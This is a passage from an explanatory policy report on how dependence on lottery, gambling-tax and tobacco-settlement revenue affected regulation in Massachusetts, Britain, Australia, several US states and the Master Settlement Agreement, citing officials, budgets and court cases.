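| 1997 | $400,000 |

The lottery could spend what remained only on displays in shops, not on television, radio, newspaper or billboard advertising. Its managers got around this by giving free-ticket coupons to radio and television stations, which endorsed the lottery on air in return, until the attorney general stopped the practice.

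Levine compared Massachusetts lottery sales per person from 1991 to 2001 with sales in Connecticut, which still advertised, and in the country as a whole. Sales of scratch tickets, the product that shop displays promoted, kept growing at about the national rate. Numbers games grew a little more slowly than elsewhere. Lotto sales fell more steeply than in the rest of the country, which the lottery's director blamed on being unable to tell people about big jackpots. But lotto sales also fell steeply in Connecticut, so the advertising cuts can't explain all of the decline.

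Total sales and the state's revenue kept rising every year. But Massachusetts introduced keno in 1993, just as the cuts began, and keno sales grew every year after that, so the comparison can't show that advertising hardly matters. The lottery might have done even better with its old budget. The figures do rule out the disaster that opponents of a restriction tend to predict.

The restriction was narrow. The legislature stopped the commercials while the lottery expanded a game with draws every few minutes. Daniel Bosley, a state representative, pointed out the contradiction at the time. He said legislators refused to fund lottery advertising so as not to encourage gambling, "yet we demand more and more money for our cities and towns", which receive the profits.

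Birmingham's cuts didn't outlast his time in power. The advertising budget began to climb again in the 2000s, and in 2015 a new treasurer, Deborah Goldberg, asked for another $2 million to help the lottery compete with casinos. Birmingham, who later joined the Pioneer Institute, said he had thought he had convinced his colleagues, but he decided he had just been in a position where "I would command and they would obey."

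### Online sales and new limits

Lottery agencies see phones as the next way to reach players. Terry Rich, who ran Iowa's lottery, told Pew in 2015 that "we don't want to be the post office". At the time, Minnesota's lottery was selling tickets at gas pumps and cash machines over the legislature's objections, and the governor had vetoed a bill to stop it. By August 2024, 12 states and Washington, D.C., were selling lottery games online, according to GBH's *Mass Lottery looks to other states for path forward online* (2024).

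Massachusetts joined them on July 27, 2026. Its lottery was making more than $1 billion a year in profit, but sales of its two big jackpot games had dropped by $159 million in fiscal 2025, according to the Franklin Observer's *Annual Lottery profits continue to hover above $1 billion*. The state earmarked the online profits for child care, and the Franklin Observer gave an estimate of $70 million for the first year. Players bet over $110 million online in just under a month, according to Ella Adams's *Online lottery draws 23,000 new accounts, $110M in bets* (2026). Most of that money goes back to players as prizes, so the total is still a poor measure of profit.

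The online lottery has stricter rules than lottery sales in shops. Players must be 21 instead of 18, can't use credit cards, and can limit their deposits and play or exclude themselves, according to the trade publication Gaming Intelligence. CommonWealth Beacon's *Safety tweaks built in online lottery charges toward legalization* recounts that the attorney general, Andrea Campbell, pressed for safe app design in 2023. These rules protect players, though the optional limits do the least for people who don't want to set them.

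An online account also records every bet. The lottery can use that record to spot a player in trouble or to work out which offer will bring that player back. Suppliers already promote the commercial use. In Gaming Intelligence's *AI and personalisation in iLottery* (2026), an executive at Scientific Games, a large lottery supplier, explains how AI and personalization can drive growth in online lotteries.

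Texas, by contrast, moved to stop online lottery sales in 2025. Private couriers had been selling tickets through apps, and within five years shops they owned had become the state's top sellers. Couriers accounted for an estimated 9% of draw-ticket sales, according to a bill analysis for the Texas Legislature. The state lottery commission allowed courier sales for years. Then legislators accused it of aiding possible money laundering through a bulk purchase of tickets, and the Senate voted unanimously to make online sales a crime, as the Texas Tribune's *Texas lottery bans online sales through third-party couriers amid mounting criticism* (2025) reported.

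The final law banned online sales, capped a single purchase at 100 tickets and abolished the lottery commission. A licensing department took over in September 2025. The law also set an end date for the lottery. *Texas Lottery Commission to be disbanded as state game gets new restrictions* (Texas Tribune, 2025) gives that date as 2029, but a Texas Legislature analysis of the bill gave 2027 unless a review extended it.

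Texas did this during a two-year decline in its lottery, so falling revenue doesn't always make a state more permissive. But the revenue at stake was modest, because some of the couriers' customers would buy their tickets in shops instead. Legislators also acted more on complaints about fraud and unfair competition than on complaints about people gambling too much.

### Is the state a better operator?

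Defenders of state lotteries say that nobody has to play, that the public likes the games, and that someone worse would run them if the state didn't.

Nobody has to play, and players aren't as naive as critics suppose. In the 1998 survey, 63% of those who had played in the past month thought their favorite game returned 25 cents or less of each dollar, but the average was actually 55 cents. Most knew they had lost money over the year. But a Penn Wharton analysis that the National Taxpayers Union cites estimated that people would spend 43% less if they understood the math better. Both could be true, since someone can know that a lottery is a bad bet and still not grasp odds of one in several million. The case for free choice would be stronger if lotteries had to publish those odds.

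State lotteries are popular. Voters used referendums or initiatives to approve nearly three-quarters of those that existed in 2007. But they could choose only between a Revenue Lottery and no lottery, and had no option to vote for one that paid out 90% in prizes.

The claim that people would only gamble elsewhere is weaker. The economist Melissa Kearney tested it in *State Lotteries and Consumer Behavior* by examining how household spending changed when a state introduced a lottery. The money came from other household spending, not from other gambling. The claim is stronger for daily numbers games, which copied an illegal game that was already popular in many cities.

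State ownership has one advantage for a legislature that wants to restrain its lottery. Massachusetts could nearly end lottery advertising by changing a line in its budget, whereas a private company would have paid for its own ads. But a private company would have had to follow the federal advertising rules, and its regulator wouldn't have had to defend the company's sales. Britain has a private company run its national lottery for about 5% of sales, so a government can keep the public revenue without selling the tickets itself.

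## How did reliance on gambling taxes affect regulation?

Even a government that doesn't sell bets itself loses tax revenue when a rule reduces gambling. Britain, Australia and the United States all tax private operators but depend on the money to very different degrees. British gambling duties raise about £4 billion a year, or 0.3% of all public receipts, according to the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), Britain's official forecaster. Australian states and territories get about 8% of their tax from gambling. US states get about 0.2% of theirs from sports betting, which most of them legalized after 2018. If dependence were the main cause of weak rules, Australia's rules should be by far the weakest, and a British chancellor should care little about the revenue lost to a new rule.

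### Britain's £100 machines

Fixed-odds betting terminals, introduced in British betting shops in about 2001, are touchscreen machines that offer roulette and similar games. Until 2019, a player could stake up to £100 at a time. Machine games duty, which covers these terminals and other slot machines, raised £502 million in 2013–14 and £707 million in 2016–17, although the number of terminals fell slightly. OBR's *Machine games duty and fixed-odds betting terminals* (2018) attributes most of the growth to higher profits per terminal and a higher tax rate. In March 2015, the tax on the terminals' profits rose from 20% to 25%, so the Treasury stood to lose more revenue from any cut to the maximum stake.

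In 2017 the government proposed cutting the maximum stake on fixed odds betting terminals to between £50 and £2. In May 2018 it chose £2, the strictest option. Matt Hancock, the culture secretary, called the machines "a social blight". But according to the press release, *Government to cut Fixed Odds Betting Terminals maximum stake*, the government would link the change to a rise in remote gaming duty, the tax on online casino games, at a later Budget to cover the loss to the public finances. The reform therefore had to be fiscally neutral, with any lost revenue made up elsewhere. The press release gave no starting date for the new limit.

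By July, members of the House of Lords were asking why the stakes had not yet been reduced. According to Hansard, Parliament's official record, a minister replied that "we have said all along that the move should be revenue neutral". He said the government could reduce the stakes once the new duty was in place. One member suggested that the Treasury was delaying the change because it made money from the machines. The minister denied this and said the culture department was in charge, though he accepted that the Treasury was responsible for the duty. He also gave other reasons for the delay, including the need to notify the EU, a shortage of parliamentary time because of Brexit, and expected job losses in betting shops.

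### What the Treasury expected to lose

Philip Hammond, the chancellor, set the date in his Budget of October 29, 2018. Remote gaming duty would rise from 15% to 21% in October 2019, and the £2 limit would start at the same time. Racing Post's *FOBT stake cut set for next October* quotes him as saying that the higher duty was "to fund the loss of revenue". *Budget 2018 policy costings* (2018) contains the Treasury's estimates, in millions of pounds:

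| Financial year | Effect of the £2 limit | Effect of the higher online duty | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–20 | −120 | +130 | +10 |
| 2020–21 | −245 | +255 | +10 |
| 2021–22 | −255 | +265 | +10 |
| 2022–23 | −260 | +280 | +20 |
| 2023–24 | −270 | +295 | +25 |

The Treasury therefore expected a net gain of £75 million over five years, although the estimates depended heavily on guesses about how gamblers would respond. One guess was that some people would switch from betting shops to online gambling, and the forecast for the online duty included the extra tax from them. The government was replacing revenue from one harmful product with revenue from another, and expected some of it to come from the same gamblers.

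The first year's loss covers only October to March, so keeping £100 stakes for another six months would bring the Treasury roughly £120 million if the online duty couldn't rise any sooner. If the stake cut and the duty rise could be brought forward together, the Treasury had no financial reason to delay.

### A resignation and a new date

Many members of Parliament (MPs) had expected the limit to take effect in April 2019. Three days before the Budget, the Conservative MP Peter Bottomley proposed a motion, *Fixed Odds Betting Terminals* (2018), stating that tax receipts did not justify keeping higher stakes after that month. On November 1, Labour's Tom Watson required Jeremy Wright, who had replaced Hancock, to explain the October date to the House of Commons.

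Wright made the revenue argument openly, telling MPs that money from the machines "has to be replaced, or public services will have less funding", according to the copy of Hansard in Parallel Parliament's *Fixed Odds Betting Terminals* (2018). He said the duty therefore had to rise on the same day as the stake fell, and online companies needed notice of the new rate. He said he had also considered jobs in betting shops, but not the bookmakers' profits.

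Wright denied any delay. He said that the government had never published a date, and that MPs had complained in June about a plan to wait until April 2020, so October 2019 was early. Watson said that ministers had led both sides of the House to expect April 2019. Iain Duncan Smith, a former Conservative leader, recalled that the industry had thought it needed only nine to twelve months, which also pointed to April or May. Wright was correct about the published record, but that did not answer MPs who had relied on what ministers told them.

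Tracey Crouch, the sports minister who had led the review of the machines, resigned that day. *Tracey Crouch resigns* (Kentish, 2018) quotes her letter to the prime minister, in which she blamed the date on "commitments made by others to those with registered interests". She seems to have meant MPs with declared links to the gambling industry. Clive Efford, a Labour MP, instead told the Commons that the Treasury was the biggest profiteer from the machines and had won the argument inside government. Crouch was better placed to know, but she doesn't name anyone or describe the commitments in the passages Kentish quotes.

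Bookmakers stood to gain from the delay. Watson put its value to them at £900 million, which looks too high. Crouch estimated that people would lose £1.6 billion on the machines between the announcement in May 2018 and October 2019. At that rate, they would lose a little under £600 million in six months.

During the debate Sarah Wollaston, a Conservative MP, proposed bringing the online duty forward as well. Wright didn't take up the proposal, and five days later he repeated in a written answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Gaming Machines* (2018), that there was "no delay as no date had previously been set". On November 14, in a written statement available from Parallel Parliament (2018), the government moved both changes to April 2019, as Wollaston had proposed, saying Parliament had been clear that it wanted the limit sooner. A Labour politician quoted in LabourList's *Government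 confirms U-turn on delay to FOBTs maximum stake* (2018) credited the reversal to Crouch's resignation and a cross-party revolt.

Ministers tied the two dates together because of revenue, as they said from the first day. Revenue doesn't explain the choice of October nearly as well, because moving both dates to April cost the Treasury nothing and the notice period that Wright had called necessary could be shortened. The rest of the delay probably came from concern for jobs, from lobbying, or from both. Fiscal neutrality still made the delay easier to defend, because ministers who didn't want to be seen protecting bookmakers could talk about public services instead.

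The tax revenue at stake also didn't stop the reform. The government chose the strictest limit it had considered once it had found other revenue to cover the estimated cost of £1.15 billion over five years. That revenue was easy to find because online companies were making large profits and paying a low tax rate. *Disappointing result for the online gaming industry*, a note on the Budget by the law firm CMS, suggests that the Treasury raised only the online gaming duty to avoid hitting high-street bookmakers twice.

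### Britain's later tax rises

The 2018 deal made the Treasury more reliant on online casino games to replace the revenue lost from machines, and later governments have increased that reliance much further. In November 2025 the government announced that remote gaming duty would rise from 21% to 40% in April 2026, and that a 25% rate on most online sports betting would follow a year later. It also abolished the duty on bingo. *Gambling duty changes* (2025) gives two purposes for the increases: raising over £1 billion a year, and discouraging companies from pushing customers toward online slots and casino games, which the government described as more harmful than other gambling.

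The new rate is partly a corrective tax, so its receipts will fall if it succeeds. It also makes future limits on gambling more expensive for the Treasury. If a new limit reduced online casino profits by £100 million, the Treasury would lose £40 million in duty, compared with £21 million at the old rate.

Politicians have found many uses for gambling taxes. SBC News (2026), a gambling trade publication, mentions calls to tax the industry to fund the health service, grassroots sports and the fight against child poverty, and former prime minister Gordon Brown wanted machine games duty to pay for help with fuel bills. In October 2026 the chancellor, John Healey, raised that duty from 20% to 25% (Dawson, 2026, *UK to raise Machine Games Duty to 25%*). The rise applies to higher-stake machines from April 2027. *Healey Lifts Machine Games Duty To 25% In Budget* (2026), an article on a gambling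 website, reports that the rise is expected to raise £135 million in its first year and that the industry has warned of almost 9,000 lost jobs. The money helps to pay for tax breaks for small shops, according to *Healey funds high street tax cuts with raid on gambling firms* (Armstrong and Koopman, 2026).

The government nearly doubled a tax on gambling companies, which it would hardly have done if the industry had captured it. The Treasury and the industry have opposing interests on tax rates, and the Treasury has been winning. Their interests coincide only when a proposed rule would reduce gambling. A chancellor who now wanted to restrict the machines would have to find the money for the shops elsewhere.

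### Australia's state budgets

Australians lose more at gambling per adult than people in any other country. The average was A$1,635 in 2022, about twice the US figure. *A better bet*, a report for the Australian think tank the Grattan Institute (Sathanapally, Griffiths and Baldwin, 2024), puts state and territory gambling tax revenue at about A$9 billion in 2022–23. Only payroll tax, stamp duty, property taxes and vehicle taxes raised more.

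Sathanapally and colleagues attribute weak gambling regulation in Australia to state governments' reliance on the revenue and politicians' fear of the industry. They consider fear the more important cause, and the revenue figures tend to support them. Gambling's share of tax has fallen in most states over the past two decades, yet by September 2024 no state had introduced mandatory pre-commitment, the reform they think would do the most good. It would require all players to set a limit on their losses before they start. Tasmania, Victoria and Western Australia had announced schemes for slot machines, while Queensland planned one for casinos only.

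The revenue at stake also looks manageable. Players lost about A$13 billion on slot machines in 2018–19, the last year before the pandemic closed venues, and governments collect about 31 cents of each dollar lost. That comes to roughly A$4 billion in tax. If problem gamblers provide around 40% of it, as the Productivity Commission estimated, halving their spending would cost about A$800 million a year. This is about 0.7% of the states' total tax revenue. A treasurer would object to losing it, but could make it up with a small increase in another tax. (Sathanapally and colleagues accept that their reforms would reduce gambling revenue, but they argue that the social costs of gambling are large enough to make this worthwhile.)

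The burden varies by state. New South Wales has about 88,000 machines, almost as many as the rest of Australia combined, and its residents lost A$1,288 per adult on them in 2023, double the average elsewhere. In Western Australia, which allows machines only in its casino, severe gambling harm is less common. New South Wales has banned political donations from gambling businesses since 2011, but Sathanapally and colleagues call its reform efforts "especially timid". Clubs there had other ways to seek influence, including the agreements that premiers signed with them before elections.

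Donations were more visible in Tasmania. Before the 2018 state election, the Labor Party proposed removing slot machines from pubs and clubs. Gambling businesses backed the Liberal Party, which won. Nearly 90% of the Liberals' declared donations came from gambling interests. These donations make the industry's preference clear, but we can't tell from them how many votes it changed.

The Northern Territory's financial interest is unusual because it has served as a low-tax licensing base for online bookmakers, whose customers can live anywhere in the country. It is also the exception to the general decline in gambling's share of tax revenue. The territory collects the money from the companies it licenses, while other governments deal with most of the customers harmed by gambling. A bookmaker that dislikes a new rule might move its license elsewhere, and the territory could then lose everything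 the company paid, even if the rule would hardly have reduced betting.

Other states gain much less from online betting. Australian governments collect an average of 11 cents of each dollar lost on betting, compared with 67 cents for lotteries. A treasurer who cared only about revenue would prefer people to buy lottery tickets rather than use betting apps. Yet annual betting losses rose from A$3.6 billion in 2008–09 to A$5.8 billion in 2020–21, helped by heavy advertising.

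### Federal retreats in Australia

The federal government is a useful comparison because the main gambling taxes go to the states. After the 2010 election, Prime Minister Julia Gillard needed the support of independent MP Andrew Wilkie to stay in power. In return, she promised mandatory pre-commitment for slot machines across the country. Voters liked the idea, but the clubs fought it. They sent mail to marginal electorates, put up billboards naming local MPs, and gave their staff T-shirts and drink coasters printed with "Who voted to put me out of work?" They reportedly had A$40 million to spend and needed only A$3.5 million. Gillard abandoned the promise in early 2012.

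Julia Gillard's government would have lost little gambling tax by keeping its promise, so fiscal dependence can't explain much of the retreat. The clubs' victory still deterred others years later. A former gambling minister in New South Wales recalled a warning that "we will do to you what we did to Julia Gillard".

Something similar happened to advertising reform. In 2023 a federal inquiry led by the Labor MP Peta Murphy recommended a complete ban on gambling ads, with support from all the main parties. Parliament passed a law in August 2026, but it didn't include the ban (Dawson, 2026, *Australian Parliament passes Interactive Gambling Amendment Bill*). The law allows three television ads an hour between 6 a.m. and 8:30 p.m. In *The strongest ever gambling reforms*, the economist John Quiggin (2026) pointed out that nothing stops companies from making each ad a minute long, and that three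 ads of that length would fill about a fifth of a commercial channel's usual advertising time.

Other parts of the law may do more. According to AdNews' *Gambling advertising laws tightened further* (2026), companies can't send special offers to new customers for 14 days after they register, or to people for three months after they leave the national self-exclusion register. Evans (2026) reports in *Australian government pushes last-minute opt-out gambling ad register* that the government also added a register for people who want to opt out of gambling ads, despite warnings to the parliamentary inquiry that it wouldn't work.

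Quiggin blames the weak limit on fierce opposition from the gambling and media lobbies. Gambling companies spent an estimated A$188 million on advertising in 2024, and most gambling advertising money goes to free-to-air television. Broadcasters' dependence on gambling revenue, rather than the government's, therefore probably influenced this decision.

### Why US states legalized more gambling

Gambling can raise money for US states without an increase in income tax, and states have often turned to it when money was short. Lucy Dadayan of the Rockefeller Institute of Government found in *State Revenues from Gambling* (2016) that lotteries spread mostly after the recessions of 1973 and 1980, and casinos after the three recessions that followed. Six states legalized casinos after 2008, mostly in response to the budget shortfalls of the Great Recession.

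The new revenue tends to fade as neighboring states open casinos of their own and new games take players from old ones. In 2015 casino revenue was 7.7% below its pre-recession level after inflation, excluding the three states that had opened their first casinos since 2008. When revenue disappoints, states look for another kind of gambling to legalize, which makes dependence self-reinforcing. But Dadayan also lists lobbying, hopes of economic development and competition between states as causes. Recessions may have strengthened all of these, so the timing alone can't show how much the budget mattered.

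Sports betting followed a different timetable. A 1992 federal law banned it in most of the country until the Supreme Court struck the law down in 2018, when the US economy was growing. Within six years, 38 states had joined Nevada in legalizing it. Politicians still talked about money. Andrew Cuomo, then governor of New York, dropped his opposition because of the revenue, and Illinois's governor, J. B. Pritzker, expected $200 million. Supporters in Colorado promised more funding for water.

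Sports betting has brought states little tax revenue. *A Bad Bet*, from the Manhattan Institute, a think tank that favors tighter rules, puts state tax revenue from sports betting at $3.3 billion in 2025, out of about $1.5 trillion in total taxes. Tobacco brought in $14.8 billion. Sports betting exceeded 1% of tax receipts only in New Hampshire.

Some of this money isn't new, because people who bet on sports may buy fewer lottery tickets. A study by Poet Larsen and colleagues, which the Manhattan Institute cites, found that online sports betting reduced lottery sales by 5% to 6% over 16 months. The 17 states in the study lost a combined total of over $100 million in revenue, mostly in New Jersey and Pennsylvania. Another study found that online betting increased lottery sales and in-person betting reduced them. The net gain probably varies a lot by state, and a high tax rate increases it.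 New York lost an estimated $151 million a year in other revenue but collected $627 million from sports betting.

### Dependence or lobbying?

Most of the states that legalized sports betting allowed it on phones and set few limits. Fiscal dependence is a poor explanation for these first rules, because a state that had never taxed sports betting couldn't yet rely on the money, though it could hope for it. Lobbying is a better explanation. Jonathan Cohen, who wrote a book about legalization, found that the industry had "helped write the bills and the regulations governing its own behavior".

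Most states also kept taxes low. In 2024 the median state took 15% of what the companies won from bettors, and only five states took half or more. A legislature interested mainly in revenue would probably have tried a higher rate, as New York did. Low rates also have an innocent explanation, since high taxes can drive bettors to illegal sites, and people may bet less in the long run if the odds get worse. But low taxes combined with light rules are what one would expect if the companies had a large part in writing the law.

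Once a state starts collecting gambling taxes, even a small amount of revenue can affect later decisions about regulation. In Colorado, legislators defeated a ban on "prop bets" (bets on events within a game, such as how many points one player scores) after opponents objected to the lost revenue. Opponents of a bill in Ohio's legislature that would ban prop bets and all online sports betting are making the same argument. Ohio collected $209 million from sports betting last year, most of it for schools.

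The Manhattan Institute replies that Ohio may not be making money at all. It estimates that legalization costs the state between $134 million and $182 million a year in medical care and child protection. To reach this estimate, it assumes that legalization increased the share of people with gambling problems by half a percentage point. It also attributes the extra medical costs of people with gambling problems to their gambling, although some of them would have been ill anyway. The institute presents the result as a rough indication. If it is even approximately right, legislators who defend the revenue are protecting a net gain much smaller than $209 million.

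Sports-betting companies can make the revenue argument as easily as a budget official can, and in a legislature that has to balance its budget every year, it sounds better than asking lawmakers to protect their profits. Ohio could separate concern for revenue from concern for profits by doing what Britain did in 2019. If it banned only the riskiest bets and raised its 20% tax on the others to cover the loss, schools would get as much money as before, and lost revenue would no longer be a reason to oppose the ban.

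## What did tobacco money do to tobacco control?

US states get money from cigarettes through legal settlements as well as taxes. In the 1990s, more than 40 states sued the tobacco companies, largely to recover what they had spent treating smokers. Mississippi, Florida, Texas and Minnesota settled separately. The other 46 states signed the Master Settlement Agreement in November 1998 with Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds, Brown & Williamson and Lorillard. These four companies sold 98% of US cigarettes in 2001, according to *Forfeiting Federalism* (2014), a law review article.

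Congress had first considered a national deal. The National Association of Attorneys General's *Powers and Duties* (2021) recounts that one bill would have made the industry pay $516 billion over 25 years without giving the companies the protection from lawsuits they had bargained for. The bill failed, and the states negotiated their own contract, which reused many of its provisions.

### What the companies agreed to stop

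Most of the limits in the *Master Settlement Agreement* concern marketing. The companies can't aim advertising at people under 18, use cartoons such as Joe Camel, put up billboards, advertise on buses, pay to have cigarettes shown in films, or sell branded T-shirts. They had to close the Tobacco Institute, their trade association, and put internal documents online. They also promised not to oppose eight kinds of state law on youth smoking, such as limits on vending machines, but kept the right to fight taxes.

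In return, the states gave up their claims over past conduct and any future claim for the cost of treating smokers. Smokers could still sue. The Public Health Law Center's *The Master Settlement Agreement* (2019) notes that the contract settles only lawsuits by state and local governments and does not protect the industry from class actions.

The contract also bars the companies from lobbying to spend the money on anything unrelated to tobacco or health, but it doesn't limit the state legislatures to those uses.

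### How payments follow cigarette sales

The companies pay every April, with no end date. The base amount was $4.5 billion in 2000 and has been $9 billion a year since 2018. An inflation adjustment raises it each year by 3% or by the rise in consumer prices, whichever is larger, and the increases compound. A volume adjustment then lowers it if the four companies ship fewer cigarettes than a fixed benchmark of about 476 billion a year. If *B* is the base amount, *I* the accumulated inflation factor, *V* the number of cigarettes shipped and *V*₀ the benchmark, the payment is roughly

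*B* × *I* × [1 − 0.98 × (1 − *V*/*V*₀)]

If shipments are 10% below the benchmark, the payment is 9.8% lower than it would otherwise be. Suppose a state is due $100 million in a year when shipments equal the benchmark, and the inflation adjustment then adds its minimum of 3% a year.

| Yearly fall in cigarettes shipped | State's payment after ten years |
|---|---|
| None | $134 million |
| 3% | $100 million |
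| 6% | $74 million |

States therefore lose money whenever smoking falls, but they may not notice until it falls by more than about 3% a year, because the inflation adjustment offsets the loss. If the companies' profits from cigarettes grow faster than inflation, a quarter of the extra profit goes toward reversing the volume cut, so the states then benefit when the companies charge more for each cigarette.

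The inflation adjustment has by now more than doubled the $9 billion base. Yet the states expected only about $7 billion from tobacco settlements in fiscal 2026, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Total FY2026 State Tobacco Prevention Spending vs. State Tobacco Revenue*. The main reason is that Americans smoke much less.

The settlement formula gives a state very little reason to want its residents to keep smoking, because each state receives a fixed percentage of the national total regardless of how much its own residents smoke. Suppose a state has 2% of the country's smokers and receives 2% of the payments. If it persuades its residents to smoke 10% less, national shipments fall by 0.2%, and a $100 million payment falls by about $200,000. The state would also lose a tenth of its own cigarette tax revenue. The revenue at stake in a single state's health policy is therefore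 mostly tax. The settlement matters more for decisions that affect whether the companies can pay at all or who sells the cigarettes.

### Protection from cheaper rivals

The signatories raised prices to cover the payments, which let companies outside the agreement undercut them. The contract compensates the signatories for lost market share by reducing their payments to the states. If their share falls more than two percentage points below its 1997 level, and economists find that the agreement was a significant cause, payments drop by 3% for each further point lost. For example, a fall from 99% in 1997 to 92% now would cut payments by 15%. A different formula applies to very large losses.

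A state can escape the cut by passing and diligently enforcing a law that "effectively and fully neutralizes" the signatories' cost disadvantage. Its share of the cut then moves to the states that have no such law or don't enforce it, and those states could in principle lose their whole payment. Once other states had passed the law, even a legislature that disliked the idea would have had good reason to do the same.

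The usual law makes outside companies pay into escrow accounts to cover possible damages in future lawsuits. Three small manufacturers sued, alleging that the laws violated antitrust rules and the Constitution's Commerce Clause. Thirty states asked the Supreme Court to step in, but it declined in October 2006, allowing the manufacturers to continue their case (Insurance Journal, 2006).

The health argument for these laws is sound. Cheap cigarettes from companies that were free to advertise with cartoons and billboards would have undone part of what the settlement achieved. But the laws also gave states a financial reason to defend the market share of the companies they had just sued.

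### Selling the future payments

Some states securitized their annual settlement payments, meaning they sold bonds backed by future payments to get the money sooner and shift the risk to investors. In 2010, Illinois sold its payments to the Railsplitter Tobacco Settlement Authority, a public corporation created for the purpose, which raised the money from investors. A trustee now receives the settlement money, pays the bondholders and returns anything left over to the state. If the payments fall short, investors can't force Illinois to raise taxes to repay them.

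When the Railsplitter Tobacco Settlement Authority refinanced part of this debt, it had to tell investors the risks. Its *Tobacco Settlement Revenue Bonds, Series 2017* (2017) lists federal regulation of cigarettes, higher cigarette taxes, a higher minimum age for buying cigarettes, smoke-free public places and products that help people quit. State health departments want most of the things that this state-created body lists as risks.

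A state that has sold all its payments and spent the proceeds should care less when smoking falls, because investors bear most of the loss. Securitization therefore doesn't necessarily make a state more lenient. But a state can still have a financial interest in tobacco sales after securitizing. Illinois still receives whatever is left over, and a state that hopes to sell more bonds needs investors to believe that the tobacco companies will keep paying.

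By April 2003, state, county and city governments in 17 states had issued about $19 billion of tobacco bonds, according to *Philip Morris makes tobacco payment, market still leery*, a report from that spring. The states that had sold bonds included Wisconsin, New Jersey, South Carolina, Louisiana, Iowa, Rhode Island and Washington. Others were preparing to sell when an Illinois judge alarmed investors.

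### The $12 billion appeal bond

In February 2000, smokers in Madison County, Illinois, brought a class action against Philip Morris over Marlboro Lights and Cambridge Lights. They argued that "lights" and "lowered tar and nicotine" were deceptive because people who smoked these cigarettes in the ordinary way didn't take in less tar or nicotine. They wanted compensation for what they had paid, not for illness. The class included about 1.14 million people. On March 21, 2003, the trial court awarded $10.1 billion (*Price v. Philip Morris, Inc*, Illinois Supreme Court, 2015).

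To appeal, the company had to post an appeal bond, which guarantees that the winners can collect if the appeal fails. Illinois rules required the bond to cover the judgment plus interest and costs, and Judge Nicholas Byron set it at $12 billion. On March 27, Philip Morris warned the state attorneys general in a letter that it was "presently uncertain" whether it would make its next settlement payment, $2.6 billion due on April 15 (Washington State Office of the Attorney General, 2003).

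Philip Morris was also asking Illinois lawmakers to pass a bill limiting appeal bonds. In a statement quoted in KFF Health News' *$12B Bond Could Affect Philip Morris Settlement Payments*, Matthew Myers, president of the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, called the warning a "blackmail threat" meant to get the bill passed. Richard Daynard, a law professor and anti-tobacco advocate, thought the company could pay its debts and was using the attorneys general to pressure the legislature.

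The company's lawyer, William Ohlemeyer, said its net worth was "south of $12 billion", and a Merrill Lynch analyst agreed that it couldn't post the bond. The Associated Press' *Multibillion-dollar lawsuit may spell delay in tobacco payments* explains why states took the threat seriously. Vermont had already spent the $13 million it expected from Philip Morris, mostly on health programs, and Washington had spent its $53 million on things like children's health insurance and immunization. California's controller warned that the state would run low on money by August. These sums were small next to a state budget but hard to replace at two weeks' notice in an economic downturn.

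The verdict also threatened tobacco bond plans in New York, Missouri, Oregon and California, and Virginia canceled a $767 million sale, according to Governing's *The Drag On Tobacco Bonds*.

Thirty-seven attorneys general, joined by the National Conference of State Legislatures, filed a brief on April 7 asking Byron to reduce the appeal bond. According to the Washington State Office of the Attorney General, they asked for an amount that wouldn't disrupt the payments but would be "sufficient to protect the interests of Illinois consumers". They denied acting for Philip Morris and argued that a bond big enough to bankrupt it would be self-defeating, because the smokers would also lose their security. They also told the company that they would sue if it missed the payment.

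The states did not contest the verdict. Christine Gregoire, the Washington attorney general who had helped negotiate the settlement, said before the filing that the states would address only the size of the bond. "If Philip Morris ultimately loses, the company should pay," she said.

The brief warned of "a substantial, immediate, and unexpected revenue shortfall", and Bill Pound, who ran the legislatures' organization, said it had joined "solely because of the fiscal stress" on the states. The head of Ohio's tobacco prevention foundation gave Governing a different argument for keeping Philip Morris solvent, which was that it was better to have the company's products under the settlement's marketing rules.

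The amount at stake didn't decide which states signed the brief. California stood to lose the most, $330.7 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *37 Attorneys General Back Philip Morris*. Yet California, New York and Illinois seem not to have signed, judging by California Healthline's *States File Brief To Lower Philip Morris’ Appeals Bond in Illinois Decision*. Illinois had a more complicated interest. It was due more than $3 billion of the verdict in punitive damages, but another judge had temporarily barred it from collecting because it was already getting billions from the settlement.

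On April 14, the day before the payment was due, Byron reduced the appeal bond to $6.8 billion, a $6 billion note plus $800 million in cash over four quarters. Philip Morris paid the states on time. KFF Health News' *Illinois Supreme Court Lowers Philip Morris USA Appeal Bond* reports that an appeals court ruled in July that Byron had to follow the normal rule, that he restored the $12 billion bond in August, and that on September 16 the Illinois Supreme Court lowered it again to $6.8 billion and agreed to hear the case directly.

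In December 2005 the Illinois Supreme Court threw out the verdict, holding that the Federal Trade Commission had authorized the words "light" and "lowered tar and nicotine". The commission later said in another case that it hadn't. The smokers tried again, and an appeals court reinstated the $10.1 billion verdict in 2014. The Illinois Supreme Court vacated that decision in November 2015 because a lower court can't overturn a higher court's judgment, which left the 2005 ruling in place.

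With the smaller bond, the smokers would have had $5.2 billion less in security if Philip Morris had lost its appeal and gone bankrupt, and their lawyer said the bond was insufficient. It isn't clear how much the states' brief affected the bond, since the two sides were already discussing a compromise. But this is about as direct a case as the record offers of public revenue leading officials to side with an industry. The states did so on one procedural question, where both they and the company wanted the company to stay solvent.

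Some states wrote the same protection into law. Florida capped appeal bonds at $100 million about a month before a jury there returned a huge punitive verdict against the tobacco companies, according to FindLaw. That cap applied to any defendant, and such caps can be defended on general grounds, because a company that can't afford the bond can't get a mistaken verdict corrected. California's law is harder to defend that way. It limits appeal bonds for companies that signed the settlement, and its stated purpose is "to secure and protect the moneys" due under the settlement (California Department of Tax and Fee Administration, *Section 104558*, 2024).

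The conflict came up again in 2026, when Baltimore was suing tobacco companies over environmental damage. The companies claimed they could subtract anything they owed the city from Maryland's settlement payments. Under that claim, a win for Baltimore would have reduced the state's revenue. Maryland could have protected its revenue by pressing Baltimore to drop the case. Instead, it fought the companies and won in a Baltimore court, according to *Attorney General Brown Secures First-in-the-Nation Ruling Protecting Maryland’s Tobacco Settlement Funds*, a November announcement by the Office of the Attorney General of Maryland. The city's lawsuit can continue.

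### How much went to prevention

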